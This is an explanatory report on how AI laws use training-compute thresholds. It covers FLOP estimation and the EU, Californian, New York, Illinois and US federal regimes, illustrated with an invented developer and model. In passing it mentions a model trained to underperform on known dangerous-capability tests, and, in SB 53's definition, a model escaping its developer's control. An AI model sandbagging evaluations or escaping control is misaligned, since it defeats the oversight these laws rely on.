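# How many compute thresholds should AI regulation set? A single trigger compared with tiers

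## What is a compute threshold, and what does it mean to have more than one?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, written into a law or a proposal for one, above which the developer of an AI model takes on legal duties or faces a prohibition. Lawmakers use thresholds mainly for general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and do many other tasks. Some of the duties they had in mind, such as safety testing and incident reporting, seemed worthwhile only for the most capable models of the day, often known as frontier models, so the law needed a way to identify those models. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). A legislature can attach every duty to a single threshold or set several thresholds with different duties at each.

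### Counting the operations in a training run

A general-purpose model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer runs text or other data through the model, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the parameters slightly, then repeats this a huge number of times. Each arithmetic step in this process, such as one multiplication, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

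The total number of operations is easy to confuse with speed, which engineers measure in operations per second (FLOP/s). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A law-review article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Most thresholds are based on the total, though a few are based on speed.

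Take an invented developer, Halden, and its invented language model, Tern. Tern has 400 billion parameters, and Halden trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that such a model reads. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb for dense language models, those in which every parameter works on every token: six operations per parameter per token. About two of the six carry the token forward through the model, and the other four work out the correction on the way back. For Tern this gives

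6 × (4 × 10^11 parameters) × (1.5 × 10^13 tokens) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Tern's compute is therefore 360 times a threshold of 10^23 and 3.6 times a threshold of 10^25, but a little over a third of a threshold of 10^26.

Halden could also estimate Tern's training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Training Tern would take about 53 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The European Commission accepts either method, provided the developer believes the estimate is accurate within 30%. An error of that size would not change which of the three thresholds Tern exceeds, but a developer whose estimate came out at 9 × 10^24 could in fact be above the 10^25 threshold.

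There is less agreement on which operations belong in the total. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts nearly everything that adds to a model's capabilities before release, including the main training run on broad data (pretraining), later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data, even discarded samples. It excludes safety evaluations and failed experiments. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the statistical relationships between compute and performance concern pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. However, the 1% figure dates from 2024. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, has since become a major source of improvement, so excluding it is now harder to defend.

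### Why lawmakers count operations

Much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training starts. Halden already knows Tern's planned size and the amount of data, so it can tell whether it will cross the threshold. A law can then require precautions during training, such as protecting the model's parameters against theft. Tests of what a model can do come too late for that, since there must first be a model to test. They are also more open to dispute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that two competent evaluators may choose different tests and reach different conclusions, and that a developer could train a model to underperform on a known test of dangerous capabilities.

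Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so outsiders can in principle check a compute figure without seeing the model's design or data, but such checks are still mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that every regime it examined relies on developers' self-reported figures and has no independent technical way to verify them.

Training a model with more compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using what they call a rather optimistic assumption about rental rates. At that rate, Tern would cost about $25 million, not counting salaries and earlier experiments. A threshold at this level excludes most university groups and small firms without a separate exemption, at least until the price of computation falls.

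### From compute to risk

Lawmakers count the operations used to train a model because the total is a rough indicator of its risk. More training compute tends to lower prediction error, lower error tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, though none of these relationships holds in every case.

The link between compute and prediction error is the strongest. Researchers have measured it many times and describe it with formulas called scaling laws, in which error (or "loss") falls smoothly as compute grows. But a scaling law describes a given set of methods, and better methods reach the same error with fewer operations. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that error on a logarithmic scale has fallen about seven times faster across OpenAI's models since early 2026 than it did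 from 2022 through 2025. Their chart plots error against release date, not compute, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from larger training runs, which a compute threshold would register, and how much came from better methods, which it would not.

Capability does not improve steadily as error falls, either. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, were very poor at arithmetic, but the skill appeared rather suddenly when training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for partly correct answers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, such as when a calculation has to be exactly right.

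More recently, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that prediction error serve as a common measure for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that error after pretraining is an excellent research tool but does not reflect reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply from 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same error but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. It also reports that GPT-4.5 has lower error than o3 but a worse score, 137 against 149. A limit based on error alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 is the weaker model.

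A cumulative count of training compute is better here because it includes the operations used in reinforcement learning. But it counts each of those operations the same as one in pretraining, and there is no good reason to think they add the same amount of capability. It also leaves out computation after release. A model can often do better by reasoning longer or by trying a problem many times, and *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that works this way. None of the threshold regimes the paper reviews imposes duties based on computation after release.

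The link between capability and risk is the weakest of all, because much of the risk depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler point to the number and skill of people who want to do harm, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. Small models can also be dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. Lowering the threshold enough to cover such systems is a poor solution. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for several kinds of harmful campaign with that of ordinary business and academic work, and concluded that limits low enough to block the campaigns would significantly disrupt the ordinary work.

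Researchers draw different conclusions from this evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some would avoid compute thresholds because they consider them poor proxies for risk, while others would keep them only alongside more direct measures. Heim and Koessler would use compute as an initial filter to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and would base most decisions about safeguards on tests of the models themselves. The evidence does not seem to support a larger role for compute than that. This also affects how many thresholds a law should set, because adding more of them does not make compute a more precise measure of risk.

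### Four ways to arrange the lines

The simplest arrangement is a single threshold. If a law sets it at 10^25 operations, Halden must meet every duty in the law for Tern, and a rival must do the same for a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations, about fourteen times as many as Tern. If the threshold is 10^26, only the rival has any duties.

Nested lines sit one above another on the same scale, and each adds duties to those below it. The models between one line and the next form a tier. The EU's rules work roughly this way, with an indicative line at 10^23 for counting as a general-purpose model and a statutory line at 10^25 for models presumed to pose "systemic risk". Tern crosses both. Going by the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the first line would require Halden to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The second would also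 require it to evaluate Tern for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. If a legislature added a third line at 10^26 and required an outside audit there, Halden would not owe an audit for Tern, but it would for a successor trained with three times the compute.

A regulation can also set separate thresholds for different kinds of object. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on taking office, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models in general and only 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, as Harned explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Tern would have met neither model threshold, and its 16,000 chips, at about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second,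 would have fallen short of the one for clusters. But if Halden had gone on to train a second model on gene sequences with 4 × 10^23 operations, a ninetieth of Tern's compute, the order would have covered it. Somebody would then have had to decide how much biological data counts as "primarily" and check what data Halden had used.

The last arrangement keeps one compute threshold and adds a condition on company size, such as annual revenue. Imagine a law that requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations to publish a short report, and requires those with more than $500 million in revenue to run a full safety programme as well. Halden, with revenue of $80 million, would only have to publish the report, while a large company that trained an identical model would have to do both. One compute threshold would therefore create two levels of duty. The developer's ability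 to pay justifies the difference, because having a small owner doesn't make Tern any safer. A condition on training cost is different because it describes the training run rather than the company. For example, California's vetoed bill SB 1047, as amended, covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computation had cost more than $100 million.

In any of these arrangements, a threshold may trigger duties or act as a ceiling, above which training is forbidden or needs special permission. A trigger at 10^25 would give Halden more work, whereas a ceiling there would stop it from training Tern unless it qualified for an exception. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals that put a ceiling above lower tiers, with exemptions for a multinational safety consortium or for runs with strong evidence of safety. Catching a harmless model by mistake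 does more harm at a ceiling, because it prevents the model from being built instead of just wasting some effort. A ceiling is also harder to enforce, because a count made after training comes too late to stop a forbidden run. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) review proposals for international agreements and take a threshold to mean that inspectors must monitor every combination of chips large enough to exceed it, including any that a party has hidden.

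A single compute threshold is simpler, but several can match obligations more closely to the models they cover. Under a single threshold, developers estimate and regulators defend only one number, but Tern and a model fourteen times its size have the same obligations. With several thresholds, regulators can place heavier duties on the larger model, or on the biological one. But they must also define each threshold, monitor the models that cluster near it, and revise it as training methods change.

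## Which laws use a single compute cut-off, and how do they still grade their duties?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier-model law that sets a single compute threshold of 10^26 operations, with two levels of duty above it depending on the developer's revenue. Any company that crosses the threshold must publish some basic facts about its model and report serious incidents. If its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it must also run a safety programme and publish a description of it. Several federal bills have the same structure but measure company size differently, for example by spending on AI development.

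### California's SB 53

California adopted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, so it is broader than the pretraining-only count that Heim and Koessler favour.

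A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. Tern is too small to count, but Halden would become a frontier developer as soon as it started training a successor, Tern 2, with three times the compute (1.08 × 10^26 operations). On the plain wording, a start-up that fine-tunes a finished copy of Tern 2 would not become one, because it has not itself used 10^26 operations.

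A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. The figure was a concession to opponents of the bill. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) records that amendments raised the threshold from $100 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

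Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The two groups compare as follows.

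| Duty | Every developer above 10^26 | Added above $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; review it yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report on release | Website, means of contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps under the framework |
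| Internal use of models | None | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make no such statement about compliance with the framework |
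| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against safety staff; tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates for the person who reported |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Nearly all of the act's duties to look for danger or reduce it are in the right-hand column. With $80 million in revenue, Halden would have to publish seven items about Tern 2, none of which would show whether the model was dangerous. If Tern 2 could help someone build a weapon, California would probably find out only from an incident or an employee. Halden would have to report the incident, but the penalty section names only large developers, so Halden would not risk a fine under the act if it failed to report. Employees who spoke up could still go to court if Halden retaliated.

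The legislature was aware of this gap. In its findings, it states the aim of tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also accepts that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that California may then need another law.

From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training if the act will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Only the legislature can change the definitions. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the committee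 analysis.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that New York and California had disagreed over definitions, obligations and penalties, and that the amendment, signed in March 2026, brought New York into line with California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives the same compute and revenue figures for both states' laws. The forum, a think tank, adds that neither law is meant for small developers. But the compute threshold has no exemption for small companies, so it excludes them only as long as training runs of this size are too expensive for them.

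New York's act, like California's, requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a model, but only large developers need a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the act doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. New York is stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and large ones must keep the state informed about their ownership, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The state's Department of Financial Services can also make rules without a new statute, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that these may include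 further reporting requirements.

Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, though according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), many of its duties begin only in 2028. The compute threshold is again 10^26. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, many of the more onerous requirements start at $500 million in revenue.

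Illinois departs mainly by requiring an independent audit of large developers' safety practices. No other US jurisdiction requires one, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Dunne sees the three laws as apparently coordinated, with California requiring transparency, New York adding incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois adding the audit. Illinois applied the audit to the existing upper group instead of creating a third. As a result, a company whose revenue grows from $490 million to $510 million takes on more new duties in Illinois than in California, even if its models have not changed.

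AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A large jump in duties between the two groups does less harm when the extra duties are mainly to publish information. Audits cost more and reveal more than publication does, so when they are required, it matters more whether the revenue condition selects the right companies.

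These laws currently affect few companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts a handful of models above 10^26, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are roughly right, the compute threshold will exclude fewer developers each year, and the revenue condition will increasingly determine who has the heavier duties. More states may adopt the same structure, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws as signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

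South Korea also has a single compute threshold for its safety duties. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies with systems above the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and have a way to respond to safety incidents.

### SB 1047 and its cost test

California's legislature had earlier passed a different combination in SB 1047, which added a $100 million cost test to the 10^26 threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The cost test would have excluded small developers indirectly, on the assumption that they could not spend that much on one model.

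The cost test also raised the compute threshold in practice. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million in chip time, so a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. If the price of computation then halved, that figure would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26. The bill would therefore have covered fewer models as computation got cheaper, even though better methods were making each operation more productive.

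Critics at the time also argued that the bill needed a way to bring in other metrics as the technology developed, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Without one, they thought, it could end up covering routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. After the veto, state legislators shifted from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy. SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced the criterion based on the model's cost with one based on the company's revenue.

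### The federal bills

A 2025 bill comes closest to a pure single trigger. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it defines an advanced system by compute alone, above 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the parameters that training produces) on request. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

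Company size matters more in the 2026 proposals. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It largely followed the state laws, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that it excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. Under the draft, such a company could train a model of any size without becoming a frontier developer.

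Their next version dropped this exclusion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July, has one compute threshold and three levels of duty. Any entity that trains a model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is also "large" if it has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and "very large" if its revenue and spending reach $5 billion and $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check each year whether they comply with it. Very large developers would have the same duties, and a federally licensed organisation would also assess whether their framework and safeguards are adequate.

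The July text sets all of these figures and lets a Commerce Department official raise them, but not lower them. The official must review them at least every two years, taking account of inflation and of improvements in algorithms and hardware. The bill tells the official to aim for thresholds that cover every model and developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, but if better methods made models below 10^26 operations dangerous, only Congress could extend the bill to cover them.

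Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the regulator limit capability growth or the inputs to development. Training compute is presumably one of those inputs, so the regulator could set one or more ceilings on it without Congress having to write any figure into the statute.

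The AI Kill Switch Act measures compute in dollars rather than operations. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI Kill Switch Bill Unveiled*, it would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It combines SB 1047's cost figure with a company-size condition based only on AI revenue. A retailer with huge sales and a small AI business would meet California's revenue condition if it trained a frontier model, but not this one.

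### California's SB 27

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California on December 8, 2026. The bill is meant to slow AI development, so it would restrict companies far more than SB 53 does. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe its two main limits, which would begin in April 2027. The bill would cap the share of a developer's computing power that can go to frontier research and development, and would make the developer wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. It does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

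Both limits apply only to a "very large frontier developer", which must have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months. This spending includes computing power and staff pay. The compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, even though the restrictions are much heavier, and it is mainly the spending condition that excludes smaller companies. Tern meets the compute test, but neither limit would apply to Halden as long as this spending stayed below $1 billion a year.

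The same 10^25 threshold determines which models have a waiting period, and companies might avoid the waiting period by doing their research with smaller models. Lifland and colleagues also worry that the bill will cover too few developers, because the $1 billion includes only research on models above the threshold.

### Company size in place of a second compute threshold

These laws and bills would treat the same company quite differently. Suppose Halden has trained Tern 2, has revenue of $80 million a year, and has spent $400 million of its investors' money on AI in each of the past three years.

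| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Condition for the heavier duties | Halden's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, Illinois act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Basic duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over three years; a higher group at $5 billion and $10 billion | Large developer, with a framework and a yearly audit |
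| AI Kill Switch Act | None; at least $100 million of computing power | AI revenue of at least $500 million a year | Not covered |
| SB 27 | 10^25 | Research spending above $1 billion in 12 months | Not covered by the two limits |

Tern 2 is the same in every row, but Halden's duties vary because each rule uses a different financial measure over a different period.

Revenue still has practical advantages as a test. Companies already keep accounts of their revenue, and auditors check them, whereas compute figures still depend on developers' own reports. Under SB 53, a developer also knows at the start of January which group it belongs to for the whole year. But this delays reclassification, so if Halden's revenue jumped to $2 billion during 2027, it would stay in the lower group until 2028. The FRONTIER Act reduces this delay by repeating the test every month.

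Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make the most detailed case for revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*. They write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in the kind of start-up their proposal would exempt. They want to protect small companies from compliance costs, and they argue that thresholds based on compute or training cost do this badly because a start-up may have to spend heavily on a model long before it earns anything from it. A company with substantial revenue, by contrast, can pay for lawyers and auditors.

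Their argument about training cost is persuasive. Developers often build on one another's models, which makes it hard to say what a model cost or who paid for it. Their example is a model made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on reasoning examples from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind the model, at both companies, may have cost close to $1 billion. A regulator applying a cost threshold would have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of about a million. This problem could also affect the spending conditions in the FRONTIER Act and SB 27, though less severely, since each company would count only its own spending.

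Appenzeller and Perault make a weaker argument against compute thresholds, which they say become outdated because computers get faster. Faster computers do not change the number of operations in a training run, but they make a given number cheaper to reach, so more companies cross the threshold over time. Appenzeller and Perault's example is a 2023 proposal to require government approval for any model with more than 1 billion parameters, a limit that would now catch almost every developer. That limit applied to a model's size rather than its training compute, and it was very low. SB 53 also seems to avoid the problem of shared development that they identify for cost thresholds, since a company becomes a frontier developer only through the computing power it uses itself.

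The level of the revenue threshold also matters. Appenzeller and Perault consider $5 million, from a Colorado proposal, far too low, and say that $100 billion, from a Texas proposal, would probably separate start-ups from large companies. The Texas figure would exempt many companies that can easily afford an audit. A developer could have almost two hundred times the revenue that puts it in California's upper group and still be exempt.

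Revenue is partly related to risk, because a company that earns more from AI usually has more users, so a fault in its model can affect more people. But the catastrophic risks in SB 53 do not depend on a large customer base. A single user might misuse a model to make a weapon, and a model could escape its developer's control before the developer had sold anything. A revenue condition can therefore give the lightest duties to a company with a very dangerous model.

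Two rough estimates suggest that a start-up with wealthy investors could build a model above 10^26 operations with no revenue and less than $1 billion in spending. Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million covers only chip time. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that as much as 90% of a model's development cost comes before the final run, which would bring the total to about $700 million. The start-up would be in the lower group in California and outside SB 27's limits. Under the FRONTIER Act it could even spend $20 billion without becoming a large developer, because that bill requires revenue as well as spending.

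A regulator could also protect small companies by exempting them case by case. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that a start-up unable to afford even a basic audit might decide not to launch its product. Among other measures, they suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly. The law could then apply the full duties to every developer above the compute threshold, and the regulator could excuse a small company after looking at its model. This would deal with a small company that has a dangerous model better than a figure in a statute would, but it needs expert staff and gives companies less certainty.

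### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They propose that regulation focus mainly on the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than on the models themselves. They argue that rules which identify powerful models by characteristics such as training compute may soon be out of date and would be difficult for a regulator to keep updating. American law already focuses on companies in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly.

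Much of what can go wrong at an AI developer is not specific to any one model. For example, a company can have poor security or use an unreleased model carelessly in its own research. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, make a similar argument about audits. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of AI systems, computing hardware and the way a company is run, so tests of individual models cannot establish whether the company is safe. SB 53's safety framework already partly follows this principle, since it covers cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models.

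But this is mainly an argument about what the duties should cover. The law still has to identify which companies have those duties, and neither revenue nor size distinguishes AI developers from other large companies. Every law and bill in the table therefore adds a test of AI activity, usually a compute threshold. Dollar figures also go out of date. California multiplied its revenue figure by five before the bill passed, and the FRONTIER Act lists inflation among the reasons for raising its own.

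A company-size condition can substitute for a second compute threshold only while the companies with the most revenue train the largest models. Both tests would then cover roughly the same developers, and revenue is easier to check. But suppose Halden uses its investors' money to train a model with 10^27 operations, while a large software company trains one with 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 would put the heavier duties on the software company because of its revenue, whereas a second compute threshold at 5 × 10^26 operations would put them on Halden.

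Spending on AI development is a closer substitute for compute than revenue is, because it tends to rise with the size of the training run. At Heim and Koessler's rate, 10^27 operations would cost Halden about $700 million in chip time, and salaries and experiments could easily take the total past $1 billion. If Halden spent that much within 12 months, SB 27's spending condition would cover it even if it had no customers.

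## Which regimes set two or more compute thresholds, and what does each one trigger?

The EU's AI Act is the main law in force with more than one compute threshold. Developers must document general-purpose models trained with more than about 10^23 operations, and for models above 10^25 they must also look for serious risks and reduce them. Neither threshold depends on revenue, so Halden, which earns $80 million a year, would have both sets of duties for Tern. California's SB 53 wouldn't cover Tern because the model is too small.

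The other regimes with several thresholds are a US executive order that is no longer in force, a model bill, and some international treaty proposals. In the treaty proposals, the highest threshold is a limit on how much compute can be used for training.

### Which models count as general-purpose in the EU

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act set rules for AI systems according to their level of risk. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU's member states and the Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The act defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers can't easily tell from this definition whether their models qualify.

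The European Commission therefore added a practical test in its 2025 guidelines. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from a written description. The number is based on the act's preamble, which suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with ten billion parameters after about 1.7 trillion.

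The Commission's consultation draft set the lower threshold at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the later version. The Commission raised it to 10^23 because the models on its reference list that fell below that figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not consider them representative of the models the act should cover. So the lower threshold separates general models from narrow ones and commercial developers from academic ones, but it was never meant to identify dangerous models.

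The test is also only indicative, and the guidelines allow exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 operations to transcribe speech passes the test, since it generates text, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model below 10^23 can count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act with final authority.

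### The duties at each level

The duties fall on the "provider", which is normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Providers of open-source models have fewer duties at the lower level. To qualify, a provider must release the model free of charge under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the parameters and information on the architecture. Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets out most of the lower-level duties, and Article 55 adds those for models with systemic risk.

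| Duty | Open-source model below 10^25 | Other general-purpose model below 10^25 | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
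| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack | No | No | Yes |

The first five duties mainly produce information. The technical documentation, for example, covers the model's architecture, how the provider trained and tested it, and how much computation and energy this took. A provider could meet all five without checking whether its model helps people make weapons. The last four require the provider to investigate the model and act on the results, and they continue for as long as the model exists. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin when its main pretraining run starts, so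 some of these duties begin well before release.

If Halden released an open-source model trained with 10^24 operations, it would have only the two duties on copyright and training data. If it released Tern as open source, it would have all ten. Crossing 10^25 therefore adds eight duties for an open-source developer outside the EU, compared with five for a developer that keeps its parameters private. The European Commission justifies the exemption at the lower level by saying that open models are valuable for research and already provide transparency. Neither is a strong reason to skip a safety evaluation, and a provider that finds a serious fault in an open model cannot take back the copies people have downloaded.

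### Notice, rebuttal and designation

The second threshold, 10^25 training operations, is in the act itself. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise. In the act, "systemic risk" means a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights.

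The European Commission's online text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers are expected to estimate their compute before pretraining starts, because companies plan their computing needs in advance. Halden would have to report 3.6 × 10^25 for Tern, to two significant figures, and explain how it calculated the total. If Halden had planned a smaller model at 9 × 10^24, it would not have to notify anyone at first, but it would have to keep counting compute during and after training. A long round of reinforcement learning could take the total over 10^25, which would start the two-week period.

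Halden could argue in its notification that Tern is an exception, but it would have to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast test results, that Tern does not match the most advanced models. Good safeguards would not be enough, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses the risks that those safeguards are meant to control. Halden would have to meet its duties while the Commission considered the argument. If the Commission agreed, the extra duties would end when it informed Halden, but Halden would have to notify the Commission again if the facts changed substantially.

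Rebuttal depends on how a model compares with others, and the European Commission expects the standard to rise as the best models improve. A provider whose model is a little above 10^25 may therefore have a better case each year. But the act treats successful rebuttals as exceptional, which could become difficult if most models above the threshold were well behind the leaders.

The Commission can also extend the upper level to a general-purpose model below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the model's size, test results and number of users. The duties start when the Commission informs the provider. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25, the Commission can designate that model too. The duties then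 date from the moment the model qualified, and the provider may face a fine.

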